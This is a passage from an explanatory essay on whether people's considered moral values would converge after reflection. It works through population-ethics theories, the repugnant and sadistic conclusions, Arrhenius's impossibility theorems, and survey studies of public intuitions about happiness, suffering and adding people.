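Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on chance. A moral theory has what they call free parameters, which are questions that facts and consistency leave open. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering. They still have to decide what happiness is and which experiences have the most of it. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has ever had. If antirealism is true, no objective fact determines how valuable those experiences are.

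People who aren't utilitarians face more open questions. They must choose a theory of welfare, and decide whether anything besides welfare matters and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. They must also choose a mathematical form for their values. For example, Ruth might think a second beautiful planet is worth as much as the first, while Daniel might think each further one adds less.

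People can also differ in how they reflect. When a principle clashes with an intuition, Daniel might usually keep the intuition, while Ruth prefers the simpler principle. They may also differ over which arguments they find persuasive, how much consistency matters, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. A subjectivist can't easily say that one of these ways is objectively correct, because doubts about objective correctness made subjectivism attractive to begin with.

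Two people who are likely to agree on each of many questions may still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If Ruth and Daniel had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of agreeing on all ten. The chance would be higher if one habit of mind, such as a liking for simplicity, settled several of the questions at once.

People might also give similar answers because they have similar brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this is enough. They compare it to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. That comparison assumes that only an exact match is good enough. If Ruth would find Daniel's favourite experiences nearly as good as her own, the two could give different answers and lose very little. The number of open questions therefore matters less than how much value people lose by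 answering them differently. This loss may grow as people gain power to shape the world to their exact wishes.

### Truths that fail to move people

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, which would give everyone the same target, but still far from certain. They expect that the correct moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as very weird and even alien. To converge on it, people would have to care about it as well as discover it.

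Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists think anyone who really believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat less inclined to steal. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe this and feel no reluctance to steal. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people may accept that they ought to give but still keep their money.

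Under internalism, a person who had learned the moral facts would care about them to some degree. This would make people's considered values more alike, even if most people refused to learn those facts. Under externalism, Ruth and Daniel could know every moral fact, agree about what is good, and still care about different things.

Many people might also reject the results of their own reflection. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would see no justification for favouring their partner over a stranger. They will probably buy the present anyway. Others might accept only reflection that leaves their religion or group loyalty untouched, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

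Better advice wouldn't necessarily bring people's values together. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and to produce moral arguments that no human would have thought of. They think this would remove many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. But an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them now, and people who want help only with their existing goals have no reason to ask for such arguments.

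### When one person has several endpoints

So far the question has been whether Ruth's considered values would match Daniel's, which assumes that each of them has only one set. Rawls allowed for several, and Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes about antirealism, explores that possibility in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values under-defined if the full facts about that person's beliefs and psychology don't pick out a single set.

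Gloor asks readers to imagine excellent conditions for reflection, such as a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser. The adviser can create simulated copies of the guest to test how they would think if they had read Parfit and Singer later, or grown up in another family. Even here, the guest has to make choices that could affect the result:

- A guest who reflects alone may become lonely or bored, but a guest with company may want to please the others.
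- A guest who enhances their mind may no longer trust the judgment of the person they become.
- With the outside world on pause, nobody nearby is poor or ill, so the guest may lose the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause.
- The guest must choose an order in which to meet the arguments.

No option is obviously correct. Asking which way of reflecting Daniel would choose after ideal reflection doesn't settle the matter, because we would first need to know which kind of reflection is ideal for him. Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that a person can't forever defer to a hypothetical wiser self, and that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

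Gloor also uses the image of mountains, but to make a different point from Parfit's. If realism is true, a person who could see the whole landscape of moral views would see one unmistakable mountain. Gloor expects several, each a complete and defensible way to spell out what it means to do good. He compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter both want to be fit, and neither is wrong about what fitness is, but they train to build different bodies. A person who hasn't committed to either sport might become either kind of athlete, depending on whom they meet first.

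This changes what it means to compare two people. Suppose that we could run Ruth's and Daniel's reflection many times, in every reasonable way, and record each endpoint on a scale from 0 to 100. Let W be the variance among one person's endpoints, which we take to be the same for everyone, and let B be the variance between different people's average endpoints. As in the comparison of people within and between countries, the typical distances are then

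between two endpoints of one person: √(2W)

between endpoints of two random people: √(2W + 2B)

If W is 200 and B is 50, two possible endpoints for the same person are typically 20 points apart, and endpoints for two different people are typically 22.4 points apart. Ruth's endpoint would then typically be only slightly further from Daniel's than two of Daniel's own possible endpoints are from each other. If B were zero, these two distances would typically be the same.

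The difference between the two people also becomes a range. Suppose Daniel's endpoints on euthanasia run from 20 to 60 and Ruth's from 40 to 80. Ruth might end up 60 points more in favour than Daniel, or 20 points less, or they might agree exactly. To report the average gap of 20 points, we would have to decide how much weight to give each way of reflecting, and the facts don't settle that choice either. We also can't correct for this as researchers do for unstable survey answers, because there may be no stable view underneath. The value share becomes a range for the same reason, and a world chosen by one of Daniel's possible selves might give another a low value share.

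But people's endpoints can be more or less under-defined. Gloor thinks that some people have already formed convictions they would guard throughout their reflection. Alexander and his former girlfriend, who argued a dozen times about whether it is good to create happy people, may be an example. The distance between two such people could be large and quite definite. Even undecided people may have endpoints with much in common. Daniel, for example, might be able to reach a dozen different views about euthanasia, but none on which torture for fun is good.

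### Deferring to one another

A defender of convergence can accept that intuitions would differ and still expect people to act alike. Highly reflective people would know that others had reasoned just as carefully and reached different conclusions, so they might treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and act on the combined judgment of everyone. Suppose Ruth and Daniel start 40 points apart and each moves 90% of the way to the average of all considered opinions. The views they act on would then be only 4 points apart, and they would make nearly the same choices even though their intuitions hadn't changed.

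This is most persuasive if realism is true. People who estimate the weight of an ox do better by averaging their guesses, because there is a correct weight and their errors partly cancel out. If there is no moral truth, Ruth's intuition isn't evidence of a fact that Daniel has missed. He could still learn something about himself from it, since a person with a similar mind may have noticed an argument that would persuade him too. But if he has considered her arguments and still isn't persuaded, he has little reason to move toward her view, except as a compromise that gets both of them more of what they want.

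Even realists would have to decide whom to defer to. The average opinion of philosophers may differ from that of all living people, and Ruth and Daniel could disagree about which average to use. Deference also requires people to regard each other as equally good judges. Shinger and Shcanlon don't, because each thinks the other started from bad premises. Real philosophers have long known that able colleagues disagree with them about eating meat, and knowing this hasn't ended the disagreement.

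## Why theories of population size conflict

People who share moral intuitions may still disagree after careful thought if those intuitions contradict each other, because each person has to give one up and they may choose different ones. The best-known case is population ethics, where philosophers have proved that several judgments most of them find obvious can't all be true.

One example is enough to compare the main theories. In world A, 10 billion people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. In world Z, 2 trillion people each have a welfare of 1. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so lives in Z are barely worth living. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, pictured them as painless but drab, with nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". Suppose A and Z are equal in everything else that matters, such as justice.

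### Sums, averages and thresholds

Totalism is the view that a population is better the greater its sum of welfare:

V = Σ wᵢ

Here V is the value of a world, wᵢ is the welfare of person i, and Σ means the sum over everyone. A's total is 10 billion × 100, or 1 trillion, and Z's is 2 trillion, so a totalist prefers Z. Parfit compared Z to a vast heap of milk bottles, which can hold the most milk even if each contains only a drop.

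The same arithmetic applies however many people live in A. It implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept.

Averagism ranks populations by their average welfare, where n is the number of people:

V = Σ wᵢ / n

Average welfare is 100 in A and 1 in Z, so an averagist prefers A. But an averagist must also prefer a world with one person at 101 to A, with its 10 billion people at 100. Averagism has a worse implication when lives are miserable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, it implies that a world with one person in constant torment is worse than a world with millions of people whose torment is very slightly milder.

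The economist Yew-Kwang Ng formulated a compromise in which extra people matter less as the population grows. It multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, f(n) approaches 10 in a large population, so A scores about 1,000 and Z about 10. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, found a serious problem with this. Start with one person at 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so it would be better to add the person whose life is bad. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion: it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Averagism implies it too. Adding one tormented person to A lowers the average less than adding a billion people at 90.

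Critical-level views keep the sum but count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold c:

V = Σ (wᵢ − c)

If c is 5, each person in A adds 95 and each person in Z subtracts 4, so A scores +0.95 trillion and Z scores −8 trillion. But this view also implies an even stronger sadistic conclusion. A world of 10 billion people in torment at −100 scores −1.05 trillion, so it counts as much better than Z, where every life is worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought the name "sadistic" unfair, because people who hold the view would regret the tormented lives, but he couldn't see how the view could be true.

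The view also implies a milder repugnant conclusion for lives just above the threshold. A world of 2 trillion people at 6 scores 2 trillion and beats A. Parfit thought this much easier to accept if lives at that level are reasonably good. In this example, the view ranks Z above A if c is below about 0.5, and A above Z if c is higher. So if Ruth sets c at 0.4 and Daniel sets it at 0.6, she prefers Z and he prefers A, even though their theories are almost the same.

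### Views that treat some lives differently

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A strict version compares two worlds by looking only at the people who exist in both:

advantage of A over Z = Σ [wᵢ(A) − wᵢ(Z)], added up over people in both worlds

If all 10 billion people in A would also exist in Z, each would be 99 points worse off there, so A is better by 0.99 trillion points. The other 1.99 trillion people in Z don't count. But if no one exists in both worlds, there is nothing to add up, and the view gives no ranking. Most choices about the distant future are like this second case, because almost any large change in policy affects who meets whom and which children they have.

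The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an everyday version of the problem. A woman is ill, and a child she conceived now would have a permanent handicap. If she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But the later child would be a different person from the one she would conceive now, so waiting isn't better for either child, and a strict person-affecting view gives her no reason to wait for the child's sake.

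Neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, has a related difficulty. Suppose we could add Ana to world A at a welfare of either 50 or 100. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, yet the second is clearly better for Ana. A defender of neutrality can reply that worlds with and without Ana are not precisely comparable, which removes the contradiction but leaves many choices without an answer.

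The asymmetry is the view that adding a happy person is neutral and adding a miserable person is bad. Nearly everyone accepts the second claim. The view runs into trouble when a choice involves both kinds of life. Suppose one of the people in A has a welfare of −1, and A and Z have no one in common. On a simple version of the asymmetry, Z is then better than A, and so is an empty world, because the billions of excellent lives in A can't make up for the bad one. A defender can let happy lives offset miserable ones, but then has to explain how a happy life can be neutral and still offset a miserable one.

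Another group of views adds up welfare but multiplies suffering by a weight λ greater than 1:

V = (sum of positive welfare) − λ × (sum of negative welfare, ignoring the minus sign)

If the weight applies to whole lives, it doesn't change the value of A or Z, because neither contains a bad life. If it applies to suffering within lives, the value of Z depends on how its people come to have a welfare of 1. A drab life without pain still scores 1. But a life with 50 points of happiness and 49 of suffering scores −48 when λ is 2, so a world of such lives is terrible.

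Giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not rule out what Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the very repugnant conclusion. Suppose we add 5 billion people in torment at −100 to world Z. The total falls to 1.5 trillion, so a totalist still prefers this world to A. With λ at 3, the score is only 0.5 trillion and A ranks higher. Doubling the number of barely good lives to 4 trillion raises the score to 2.5 trillion, and A ranks lower again. A larger fixed weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed to outrank A. Someone who cares only about suffering avoids the problem but, as Parfit noted, must think that the painless destruction of all life would be best.

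| View | Score of A | Score of Z | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Z |
| Averagism | 100 | 1 | A |
| Ng's compromise, k = 0.9 | about 1,000 | about 10 | A |
| Critical level, c = 5 | +0.95 trillion | −8 trillion | A |
| Strict person-affecting view, A's people also in Z | 0.99 trillion ahead | – | A |
| Strict person-affecting view, no one in both | – | – | Silent |
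| Asymmetry, no one in both | – | – | Silent |
| Extra weight on bad lives | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Z |

One side can lose much more than the other from these differences. Suppose A and Z are the only feasible worlds and the empty universe is the reference world. If a believer in the critical level chooses A, the totalist's value share is 0.5. If the totalist chooses Z, the value share of the believer in the critical level is −8 / 0.95, or about −8.4.

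### From A to Z in small steps

People who reject totalism can still be led towards the repugnant conclusion, because Parfit's mere addition argument starts from premises that many of them accept. Parfit set the argument in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. In world A, 10 billion people live in Europe, Asia and Africa at a welfare of 100. The Americas are empty.
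2. World A+ also has 10 billion people in the Americas, at 50. Their lives are well worth living, and they harm no one. Neither group knows of the other, so the inequality isn't an injustice. It is hard to believe that the extra people should never have existed, so A+ is not worse than A.
3. In Divided B, both groups live at 80. The worse-off people have gained 30 points each and the better-off have lost only 20, so total welfare is higher and equally shared. Divided B is better than A+.
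4. In B, people have crossed the ocean and the two groups have become one. This changes nobody's welfare, so B is as good as Divided B.

B is therefore better than a world that is not worse than A, so B can't be worse than A. Yet most people who compare the two directly think it is worse to have twice as many people, all worse off. Repeating the steps leads to C, D and eventually a world like Z.

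Parfit separated the two questions in reply to the objection that the argument is a trick because the original people lose in the end. If A+ were the real world and never changed, would it have been better if the worse-off group had never lived? And would a change from A+ to B have been an improvement? Most people would still answer no to the first and yes to the second.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a shorter version that gets from A to Z in two changes. The first raises everyone's welfare in A from 100 to 101 and adds 1.99 trillion people at 0.4. The original people are better off, and the new ones have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement. The second change gives everyone a welfare of 1, which raises the total from about 1.8 trillion to 2 trillion and removes the inequality. If both changes are improvements, Z is better than A.

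Averagists and believers in a critical level object to adding the 1.99 trillion people, while Parfit, in 2016, objected to the levelling. In a very similar example, he argued that a world with no art, science, deep love or friendship is worse than one where some people have these things, even if the world without them has more total welfare and shares it equally. On this view, excellent lives are "lexically" better than barely good ones, meaning that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones.

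This reply is less convincing against a long series of small losses, since the best-off people lose very little at each step. Parfit answered that the value of different kinds of life is imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though being the first writer is worse than being the second. Similarly, each world in the series might be no worse than the one before it, while the last is much worse than the first.

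To make this work, Parfit had to deny a very natural judgment about two worlds with the same number of people. In the first, some people live at 101 and a million times as many live at 95. In the second, everyone lives at 99. He had to say that the second world isn't better. He admitted that this was implausible in itself, but he found the repugnant conclusion harder to believe.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Without it, each step in a series could be an improvement even though the last outcome is not better than the first. Huemer replies that people whose preferences run in a circle would pay a little for each exchange and end up poorer, with what they had at the start. Arrhenius says he can restate the problem in terms of what people ought to do, without using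 transitivity, and that the result is a situation in which every available act is wrong.

### A proof that no theory keeps everything

Mere addition creates trouble for particular theories, but someone might still hope to find a new one that avoids all the bad results. In 2000 Arrhenius proved that no theory that ranks every possible population by welfare alone can meet all of these conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are equally large and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
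- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Limited priority.** For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- **No repugnant conclusion.**
- **No sadistic conclusion.**
- **No preference for inequality.** An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

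The proof finds four worlds that these conditions rank in a circle. Let 4, 3, 2 and 1 be four very low welfare levels, all just above zero. Because the repugnant conclusion is ruled out, there is some group of excellent lives, E, that is at least as good as any population of barely good lives. The four worlds are:

- Crowd: a huge number of people, all at level 2.
- Flawed: E, another n excellent lives, and one slightly bad life.
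- Small: E and n + 1 people at level 4.
- Large: E and so many people at level 3 that the world is as populous as Crowd.

Each comparison uses a different part of the list.

1. Crowd is at least as good as Flawed. Replace the slightly bad life in Flawed with a huge number of lives at level 1. This can't be worse, or the sadistic conclusion would be true. With enough of these lives the average falls below 2, so an equal population of the same size at level 2 is at least as good, and that is Crowd.
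2. Flawed is at least as good as Small, by limited priority.
3. Small is at least as good as Large. E is at least as good as an equal population of Large's size at level 4, which in turn is at least as good as Large, because it has a higher average. So E alone is at least as good as Large. If adding the people at level 4 to E isn't bad, Small is at least as good as E and therefore as Large. If it is bad, adding the bigger group at level 3 is at least as bad.
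4. Large is better than Crowd, by dominance.

Crowd is then at least as good as a world that is better than Crowd, which is impossible.

The theorem assumes that any two worlds can be ranked, so someone who thinks that some can't be ranked can reject that assumption. Arrhenius doubted that a person who cares only about welfare would have a good reason to think so. His 2011 theorem doesn't assume that all worlds can be ranked. It also doesn't require a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so accepting that conclusion doesn't help. Instead it uses a condition that is only slightly more demanding than avoiding the very repugnant conclusion. Some number of excellent lives must be at least as good an addition to any population as some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The theorem's other conditions are also weaker than they might be. One requires only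 that gains to enough worse-off people can outweigh a slight loss to one well-off person.

The proof's remaining gap is its assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who holds a lexical view can deny this, but later theorems about choices with uncertain outcomes apply to lexical views too.

### Giving up an intuition, or never having it

Arrhenius concluded that "our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent". Philosophers respond to the theorem of 2000 by giving up different beliefs. Totalists accept the repugnant conclusion, while averagists and believers in a critical level accept the sadistic conclusion. A person who judges each world by its worst-off member gives up limited priority, because on that view no number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life. Theodore Sider devised a theory on which inequality is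 sometimes better, and rejected it for that reason.

So Ruth and Daniel could start with the same six intuitions and still want very different worlds because of small differences in how strongly they feel them. If Ruth finds the sadistic conclusion slightly more horrifying than the repugnant one, she may become a totalist who would choose Z. If Daniel finds the repugnant conclusion slightly more horrifying, he may adopt a critical level and think Z worse than an empty universe.

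The disagreement might not reflect a stable difference between people. If everyone gave up one of the six intuitions at random, two people would give up different ones five times out of six. One person who repeated the same reflection would also give up a different one the second time five times out of six. Most of the apparent divergence would then be what Yudkowsky calls spread.

If people do share the intuitions, they should feel some attraction to the one they reject. Huemer, for example, defends the repugnant conclusion but calls it counterintuitive, and he tries to explain the feeling away. He suggests that we imagine living in each world and prefer the smaller, happier one for selfish reasons. He also suggests that we can't really picture large numbers, so a billion lives and a trillion feel much the same. Parfit rejected the conclusion but felt the attraction of the intuitions that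 lead to it, and he admitted that his own way of avoiding it was implausible.

Other people may never have had all six intuitions, or the closely related ones behind mere addition. Alexander and his former girlfriend may be examples, since neither seems to have reluctantly given up an intuition when they disagreed about creating happy people. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that it is wrong to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference. On this view, hardly any life is worth starting, so the choice between A and Z is no longer much of a dilemma. Erik Carlson has doubted whether the sadistic conclusion is unacceptable.

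Published positions are weak evidence about this, because a philosopher may stop feeling an intuition after years of arguing against it. Reactions also depend on the details of the case. In 1986 Parfit wrote that most people couldn't honestly wish that the extra group in A+, whose lives are well worth living, didn't exist. But as a referee for Arrhenius's paper, he wrote that most people easily believe A+ to be worse if the extra lives are only just worth living. Someone who seems to lack an intuition may have pictured a different case.

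Others reject the question. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about sharing out a community's resources. He regards utility as a theoretical device for comparing ways of doing this, not as something in people's heads that can be measured and added up across A and Z. He doesn't have to choose which of Arrhenius's conditions to drop, because he doesn't accept the framework in which they conflict.

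Rocché suggests in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* that we can read Parfit as looking for a psychological solution, a principle that people find intuitive given their current attitudes. If that is the aim, people with different attitudes may need different solutions, and some may have no paradox to solve. The theorem can then explain why Huemer and Parfit disagree, but not why Alexander and his former girlfriend do. The latter disagreement looks like a real difference in considered values. Surveys give some idea of how common such differences are among people who have never studied the theories.

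### What 29 researchers agreed on

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agreed on three claims:

1. A theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
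3. Other features of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement takes no position on whether the repugnant conclusion is true, or even whether avoiding it is desirable. The signatories include Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has argued for accepting it, and John Broome, who has doubted whether the idea of a life worth living is clear enough to base a theory on.

They also disagree about why the three claims are true. Some distrust the intuition, for reasons like Huemer's or because people imagine lives "barely worth living" as bad ones. Some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the repugnant conclusion. Others think theories meant to avoid the conclusion have similar results. Suppose 10 trillion people at a welfare of 0 exist whatever we do. Adding the people of A would raise the average to about 0.10, and adding those of Z would raise it to about 0.17, so even an averagist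 would rather add Z.

Critics objected that the statement mostly reports opinions, and that a list of eminent names puts pressure on younger researchers without giving them new arguments. Nobody surveyed the whole field, so 30 equally eminent people might have signed a statement saying the opposite. Critics also complained that the statement offers no alternative programme. Defenders replied that it gathers good arguments the field had neglected, and one author noted that joint statements are normal in other sciences.

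Another reason the statement is weak evidence of convergence in values is that it can win approval by leaving out what its signatories disagree about, as can the group statements that the Habermas Machine drafts. A totalist and someone who believes in a critical level can both accept all three claims and still make opposite choices between A and Z.

Some of the signatories think this matters little, because no one will ever face a choice between A and Z. Zuber and colleagues cite *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, by Arrhenius, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, for the possibility that rival theories agree in every practical case. Parfit had already accepted that limited resources rule out the choice, but he thought the case still tests what we value. A person who would pick Z if they could cares about different things from one who would be appalled by it,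 even if they vote for the same climate policy. How much that difference matters in practice depends on how far resources limit the worlds people can create.

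## What people think about numbers, happiness and suffering

Philosophers who disagree about population ethics have usually studied it for years, and people with unusual intuitions may be more likely to take it up. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put simplified versions of the field's questions to Americans who answer online surveys for small payments. The paper gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the samples listed for its nine experiments add up to 4,776. The results include only the 4,191 people who passed the checks.

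### How many happy people a world needs

The first experiment had 474 participants. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some always extremely happy, as if they were falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if they were being tortured. Participants in this group were asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't.

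The average answer was 75.6%. A second group imagined a world where everyone has the same mixture of happy and unhappy times, and on average they wanted 75.0% of the time to be happy. So people seem to judge a population much as they judge a single life.

Each answer implies a weight for suffering. Suppose that happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, and that an unhappy life counts λ times as much as a happy one. If a share p of the population is happy, the world breaks even when

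p = λ(1 − p), so λ = p / (1 − p)

The average answer implies a weight of about 3.1 for suffering, but participants differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation below the average would ask for 58.6%, which implies a weight of 1.4. Someone one standard deviation above it would ask for 92.6%, which implies a weight of 12.5. The first person would welcome a future with nine happy people for every unhappy one, while the second would prefer that nobody existed.

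The real differences are probably smaller than this, partly because the formula magnifies errors near the top of the scale. Raising an answer from 90% to 95%, for example, raises the weight from 9 to 19. If these answers were as unstable as the British ratings of moral dilemmas, which had a retest correlation of 0.66, the standard deviation of people's stable views would be about 13.8 points, and the weights would run from 1.6 to 8.4.

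Another reason is that torture may be more intense than falling in love. Someone who thinks it is three times as intense would ask for 75% happy people even if they gave equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

A second experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensities. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild feelings. If we take those numbers literally, the weight becomes λ = ph / ((1 − p)s), where h and s are the intensities of the happiness and the suffering.

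| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required to be happy | Weight, ignoring intensity | Weight, using the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | about 160 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Nobody's values could plausibly contain a weight that varies more than 3,000-fold between questions. A person who weighed happiness and suffering equally would need only 1% of people to be extremely happy if the rest were very mildly unhappy, yet participants wanted a clear majority. When the intensities changed, they adjusted their answers in the right direction but by far too little. So the weights describe how people answer a certain kind of question, and we can't simply put them into a formula for the value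 of a world.

In the third experiment, Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild, and that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours together neutral. Participants still asked for 61.8% happy people on average. That implies a weight of 1.6 on suffering relative to happiness, with a range of 1.0 to 2.9 within one standard deviation of the average. Everyone in that range would welcome the future with nine happy people for every unhappy one.

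In the second experiment, the range was already narrower, from 1.0 to 3.8, when both feelings were mild, so equal intensity explains only part of the change. Nobody knows what the participants would say about torture and a bliss that exactly matches it. Some might deny that any bliss could match torture, and it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed with others about facts or values.

### How the question changes the answer

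The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers to assess these experiments, and its founder, David Reinstein, published a summary of their comments. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording caused the extra weight on suffering. Participants had to say when a world becomes "overall positive", and they may have wanted a comfortable margin before using those words. Bruers suggested also asking what percentage would make a world overall negative. If people said that 75% must be unhappy, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, but would be unwilling to call a wide range of worlds in between either good or bad.

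People also demand more happiness when they have to create the world themselves. In a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues, 172 people considered pushing a button that would create a new world, and a typical answer was that the world would need about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. A smaller pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similar pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and 13 said they would still refuse no matter how many people got the pleasure. But a person can think an outcome is good and still think it wrong to hurt someone to bring it about, so these answers are poor evidence of how good people think the outcomes are.

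The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey that avoids this problem, because the pain and the reward go to the same person. The 99 respondents were asked whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in exchange for additional happy years of life. About 45% said that no number of years would be enough. Taken literally, this answer gives extreme suffering infinite weight, though few people who answer this way can have compared a minute with a million years in any detail. The article also reports that about a third of 14,866 respondents to another survey ranked "minimizing suffering" as the most important aim for a future civilisation. The centre campaigns for that aim. Ranking it first is compatible with giving suffering almost any finite weight.

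Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, studied a related question, how much more it matters to help people whose lives are going badly. They surveyed 2,068 people chosen to represent the adult population of the United Kingdom. The survey set the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 100 units. Respondents then rated the same one-point gain for people who start higher. The median rating was 80 for a move from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10. So the median respondent thought it about twice as important to help someone near the bottom as someone near the top.

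Layard and Oparina summarised these ratings with a formula in which a one-point gain for someone at level U has a value proportional to

U^(−α)

If α is 0, everyone's gains count equally, and a larger α gives more priority to people who are worse off. The median estimate of α was 0.48. The scale has no point at which life becomes worse than nothing, so α isn't a weight for suffering against happiness, but a person could apply the same priority to both.

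The British estimate also depends heavily on the method. Cooper and colleagues asked 300 British adults to choose between certain outcomes and gambles over life satisfaction. If a gain from 2 to 4 is worth 100 units, a gain from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13 in their results, depending on how the individual answers are combined. In Layard and Oparina's survey, it is worth more than 50. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants also chose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place in them. Such choices mix concern for the worst off with fear of being one of them, which may be why gambles produce stronger aversion to inequality than direct ratings do.

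Many people also struggled with the direct ratings. When Layard and Oparina asked whether the questions had made sense, 21% of respondents answered "not at all". This group's answers gave an α of −0.10, or almost no priority for anyone, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 among people who found the questions clear. Some of the apparent disagreement in the sample therefore reflects differences in how well people understood the task.

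### Adding one person

Caviola and colleagues tested whether neutrality about adding happy people is a common intuition, as is supposed. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people whose lives are exactly neutral, and to rate how one more person would change it. A rating of 4 meant the world would be equally good, and 7 meant it would be much better. The average was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants therefore thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it, which fits neither neutrality nor the asymmetry.

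This sample is too small to rule out a modest asymmetry. The two effects differed by 0.14 points, and the margin of error runs from the unhappy person mattering slightly more to the happy person mattering a third of a point more. Participants rated adding someone whose life is exactly neutral 4.23 on average, so a few of them seem to like adding people regardless of how those people's lives go.

In a follow-up with 369 people, the added person mattered more when the world was empty:

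- In an empty world, the average was 5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one.
- In a world with 10 billion neutral people, it was 4.74 for a happy person and 3.14 for an unhappy one.

Totalism implies that the person adds the same amount of value in both worlds. Averagism implies that the person determines the average in the empty world but hardly changes it in the full one. People's answers lie between these two predictions, but people may also interpret "much better" differently when there is no one to compare the new person with.

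These averages don't show how many people are neutral about happy lives, but the economist Dean Spears counted them in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019). Participants read about a happy couple who have two children and are deciding whether to conceive a third. They then judged whether various facts would be a moral reason for or against having the child. One fact was that the child's life would be full of joy, and another was that it would be full of suffering and not worth living.

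| Which facts matter morally | First version (232 people) | Second version (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the joy and the suffering | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the suffering (the strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the joy | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

About three quarters thus rejected the strict asymmetry. A milder form, in which joy counts but suffering counts more, may be more popular, and some of the ratings in the second version suggest that participants held it.

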